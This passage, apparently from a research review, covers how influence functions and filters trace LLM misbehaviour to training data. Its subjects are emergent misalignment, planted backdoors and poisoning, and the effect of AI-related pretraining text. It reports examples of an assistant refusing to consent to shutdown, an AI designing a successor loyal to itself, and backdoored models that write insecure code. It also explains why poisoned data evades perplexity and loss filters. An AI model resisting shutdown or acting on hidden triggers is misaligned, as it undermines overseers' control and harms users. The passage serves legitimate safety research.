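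One test case was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the assistant's answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one of them was about Anglican bishops. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer called Hal is sorry that the crew must leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. A search of the corpus for phrases from the answer would probably have missed both passages.

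Influence was also spread across many passages. On the team's scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together instead of copying a few. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages, which is tens of thousands out of several million, accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence.

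That suggests an ordinary failure may be hard to trace to a handful of documents. A backdoor with a rare trigger should be easier to trace, because only the poisoned documents connect the trigger to the behaviour.

These results have two limits. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the team instead checked its estimates against a related mathematical quantity that stays close to the trained model. The team also analysed only pretrained models, although the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The estimates therefore help explain why a model could produce an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another, which is what needs explaining when safety fine-tuning fails.

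Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. They attributed this to errors in approximating *H*, to uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, to the fact that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. The way to test whether influence estimates are useful in a particular case is to change the training data based on them and retrain the model.

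### Checking the estimates by retraining

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, traced emergent misalignment to particular training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. Over 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. After fine-tuning, about 45% were misaligned.

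The team defined the behaviour *f* by comparing each answer with the average answer to the same question, with misaligned and aligned answers counting in opposite directions. Without this contrast, the method might have found the examples that taught the model to give advice in general.

They then removed a fifth of the data, or 1,180 examples, and retrained. Each condition used 12 training runs.

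| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The fifth it rated least harmful | About 47% |

The estimates are clearly informative, since they beat both random choice and the classifier. But removing the 1,180 worst examples only lowered the figure from 45% to 40%, so by this test no small group of examples was responsible for the failure.

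In the addition test, by contrast, training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) made the model at least as misaligned as training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% was used. A few hundred examples were therefore enough, and the dataset contained many such sets, so finding and deleting one of them would have fixed very little.

A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, wasn't enough. When the team repeated the examples to keep the number of weight updates the same, the 59 most influential produced most of the full effect and the 59 least influential produced hardly any. Here too, the number of examples needed depends on how many updates they are used in.

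Recognising harmful content proved different from predicting its effect. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence estimates. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well. When all the examples were bad, the classifier was much less useful. Paulo and colleagues couldn't establish why some bad advice had a stronger effect. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by those traits worked less well than using the estimates.

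The rankings don't transfer well between models either, so a list of dangerous examples compiled with one model is a poor guide to which examples will damage another. On car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

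### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence function needs a specific behaviour to explain, and choosing a single answer can mislead. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned answer about taking violent revenge that also mentions identity checks and privacy. The standard method linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched details of the answer but had little to do with its malice.

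Their alternative starts from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". They replace ∇*f* with the rate at which the activation along that direction changes as the weights change. For the revenge answer, this picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the new method by filtering and retraining on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained hostile opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics, depending on the dataset. They report that the method beat standard influence functions on all four. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave the model an evil score near 1 out of 100, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high. A dataset can therefore look nearly safe as a whole and still contain a part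 that would do much more damage if used alone.

They also tried shortcuts, the fastest of which measures only how far an example's activations already point along the trait's direction. This is closer to testing resemblance than to estimating what retraining would do. It worked well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics errors.

In a more realistic test, the team trained a base model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote for training assistants. About 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. The model's score for conversation and instruction following rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the team trained on only the 5% of the data that the fastest method rated safest, the model did equally well on conversation and instruction following, with an evil score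 of 0.8. This is useful evidence that the choice of data matters outside artificial datasets, but the harm was slight to begin with, and the evil score doesn't measure refusals. The test also doesn't show which of the everyday instructions in Qi's experiments weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### Finding planted examples

Deliberately poisoned data is a good test for any search method because the experimenter knows which examples the search should find. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) planted backdoors in the kind of training data people use to raise a model's benchmark scores, then tried two simple filters. Neither filter is an influence function, but both show how a search can fail.

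One filter flagged text with high perplexity. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, it found 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. In a dataset of tweets, median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones.

The other filter flagged examples on which the model still had a high error after training on the poisoned data. In two datasets its AUROC was 0.000, so every poisoned example had a lower error than every clean one, and reversing the filter would have separated them perfectly. The paper acknowledges that searching in the opposite direction might help, but an investigator would have to know which direction to use. That depends on what the attacker planted, since gibberish poison, like that in the pretraining experiments, has unusually high perplexity.

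Even a filter that flags poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones can leave an investigator with too many candidates. Souly's formula implies that about 20 poisoned examples in 100,000 give a jailbreak backdoor a 50% success rate. If a filter found all 20 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 5,000 examples, of which only 0.4% would be poisoned. A developer who just wants a safe model could delete all of them and lose little, but an investigator would still need to work out which of them caused the failure.

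The cost of a search depends on the method. Kowal and colleagues timed theirs on 1,000 examples. The last column extends those times to the 2.15 million examples in Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised fine-tuning set, assuming the same hardware and examples of similar length:

| Method | 1,000 examples | 2.15 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 1,161 seconds | 29 days |
| Influence on a trait | 1,170 seconds | 29 days |
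| Comparison with the model's own answers | 142 seconds | 3.5 days |
| Activation along the trait's direction | 57 seconds | 1.4 days |

These times leave out the calculation of *H*⁻¹, which itself takes a lot of computation. A developer could spread the work over many machines, so a search of this size is practical. But at the same speeds, going through Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents would take about 142 years with a standard influence function and 7 years with the fastest method.

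All of this requires access to the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from poisoned models, assumes the investigator has no such access, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples and auditors of open models often can't see the training data at all. Without the data, an investigator may be able to find a trigger but not the documents that introduced it.

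### Links to pretraining text

In emergent misalignment, the narrow training data doesn't contain most of the bad behaviour, so it's unclear where that behaviour comes from. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the model already has representations of harmful personas from earlier training, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens them. Paulo and colleagues describe evidence that adjusting these representations while the model was running could raise or lower its misalignment, though not eliminate it.

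This is good evidence that the features affect the behaviour. The claim that particular pretraining text produced those features is an inference. One way to test it would be to pretrain one model with text about villains and another without it, then fine-tune both on the same bad advice.

*Alignment Pretraining* used that kind of design to study a related question, whether text about AI systems makes a model behave like the systems it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They left naturally occurring discussion of AI in some corpora and filtered most of it out of another. They added synthetic documents to other corpora, amounting to about 1% of the text. These documents described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

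They tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, for example, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| AI text in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
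|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour added only in mid-training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour added only at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that outlasted post-training. Memorised answers can't explain the effect, because it also appeared on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no matching documents. On those questions, the rate measured before post-training fell from 40% to 6%.

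The results for bad behaviour are much less consistent. The finished model was less misaligned than the baseline when the documents were added throughout pretraining, but more misaligned when they were added late. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Whatever the reason, finding a suspicious kind of text in a corpus isn't enough to tell whether it made the finished model worse or better.

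A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a failure to understand the questions could partly explain the baseline's 44.7% and the 50.8%, but not the 73.5%. Each condition had only one training run, because a run cost about $35,000. The paper's error bars cover only changes in how the team worded and ordered the questions.

The amounts of text were also large. Even the models that got the synthetic documents late received about 500 million tokens of them, more than a thousand times as much text as Souly's 250 poisoned documents. The questions tested what a model would choose in a described situation, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The experiment therefore links a broad category of pretraining text to a broad tendency, but it doesn't identify particular documents, and it isn't evidence that a little pretraining text can defeat safety fine-tuning.

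### Claims about released models

Outside the laboratory, people often attribute a model's odd behaviour to its training data. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write less secure code. This resembles Hubinger's backdoor, in which a year in the prompt led to flawed code, and raises the question of whether someone planted it.

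Comparing prompts with and without the sensitive words can show that the words affect the model's code, but several explanations would fit that result. Someone might have planted a backdoor. Training the model to avoid certain political subjects might have worsened its code as a side effect, much as narrow training has broader effects in emergent misalignment. The words might also appear near poor code in the pretraining text, or the political detail might worsen the code because it is irrelevant to the task.

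The missing control is a copy of the model trained without the suspected data, which only DeepSeek could produce. Outsiders can run weaker tests that rule out some explanations. If equally odd but politically neutral words had the same effect, distraction would be the likely cause. If other companies' models reacted to the sensitive words in the same way, the effect could be explained without anything specific to DeepSeek's training. Neither test could distinguish a deliberate backdoor from an accidental one, because the two can produce the same behaviour.

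Some people who write jailbreaks claim that their published prompts have since entered training sets. This is plausible, but it would take much more evidence to show that the prompts made a model easier to jailbreak.

If a newer model can recite a long, unusual prompt from its first few words, the prompt was probably in its training data. Compliance alone doesn't show this, because most jailbreaks worked on some model before anyone published them. A better test would compare published prompts with unpublished ones by the same author in the same style. If the published prompts worked better only on models trained after publication, training on the published text would be a plausible cause, though the author might have published the best prompts. Determining whether it was the cause would require retraining the model without that text.

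Publishing jailbreaks could also make a model more resistant to them, if a developer pairs them with refusals in the safety data. The pretraining experiment with documents about misaligned AI is another reason not to assume that more bad examples on the web make an assistant worse.

### Whether an ordinary jailbreak can be traced

None of these studies has traced an ordinary jailbreak to particular training examples, and often there may be none to find. A jailbreak uses general abilities, such as following instructions, reading a code or playing a role. If those abilities resemble the behaviours that Grosse and colleagues studied, the model learned them from a huge number of documents, and removing a few would make no difference. Removing all of them would stop the jailbreak, but it would also make the model useless.

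A jailbreak can also be a sign of poisoning. *ToxScreen* reports that some backdoored models become broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, even though the attacker planted a narrower backdoor. The question of whether the jailbreak would have worked without the poisoned data might then have a clear answer, but an investigator would need an unpoisoned copy of the model to find it.

Looking for missing data is more promising. If a model complies with encoded requests because its safety data contained none, no ranking of the existing examples will reveal the cause. But the influence formula doesn't require *z* to be in the training set, so a developer could calculate which new refusals would most reduce compliance, add them, and retrain to check. If this fixed the failure, it would show that the new examples were sufficient, but not that their absence had caused the failure, because enough refusals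 might also suppress a failure with a different origin. The case for missing data would be much stronger if the retrained model still answered harmless encoded requests and the same number of unrelated refusals didn't work as well.
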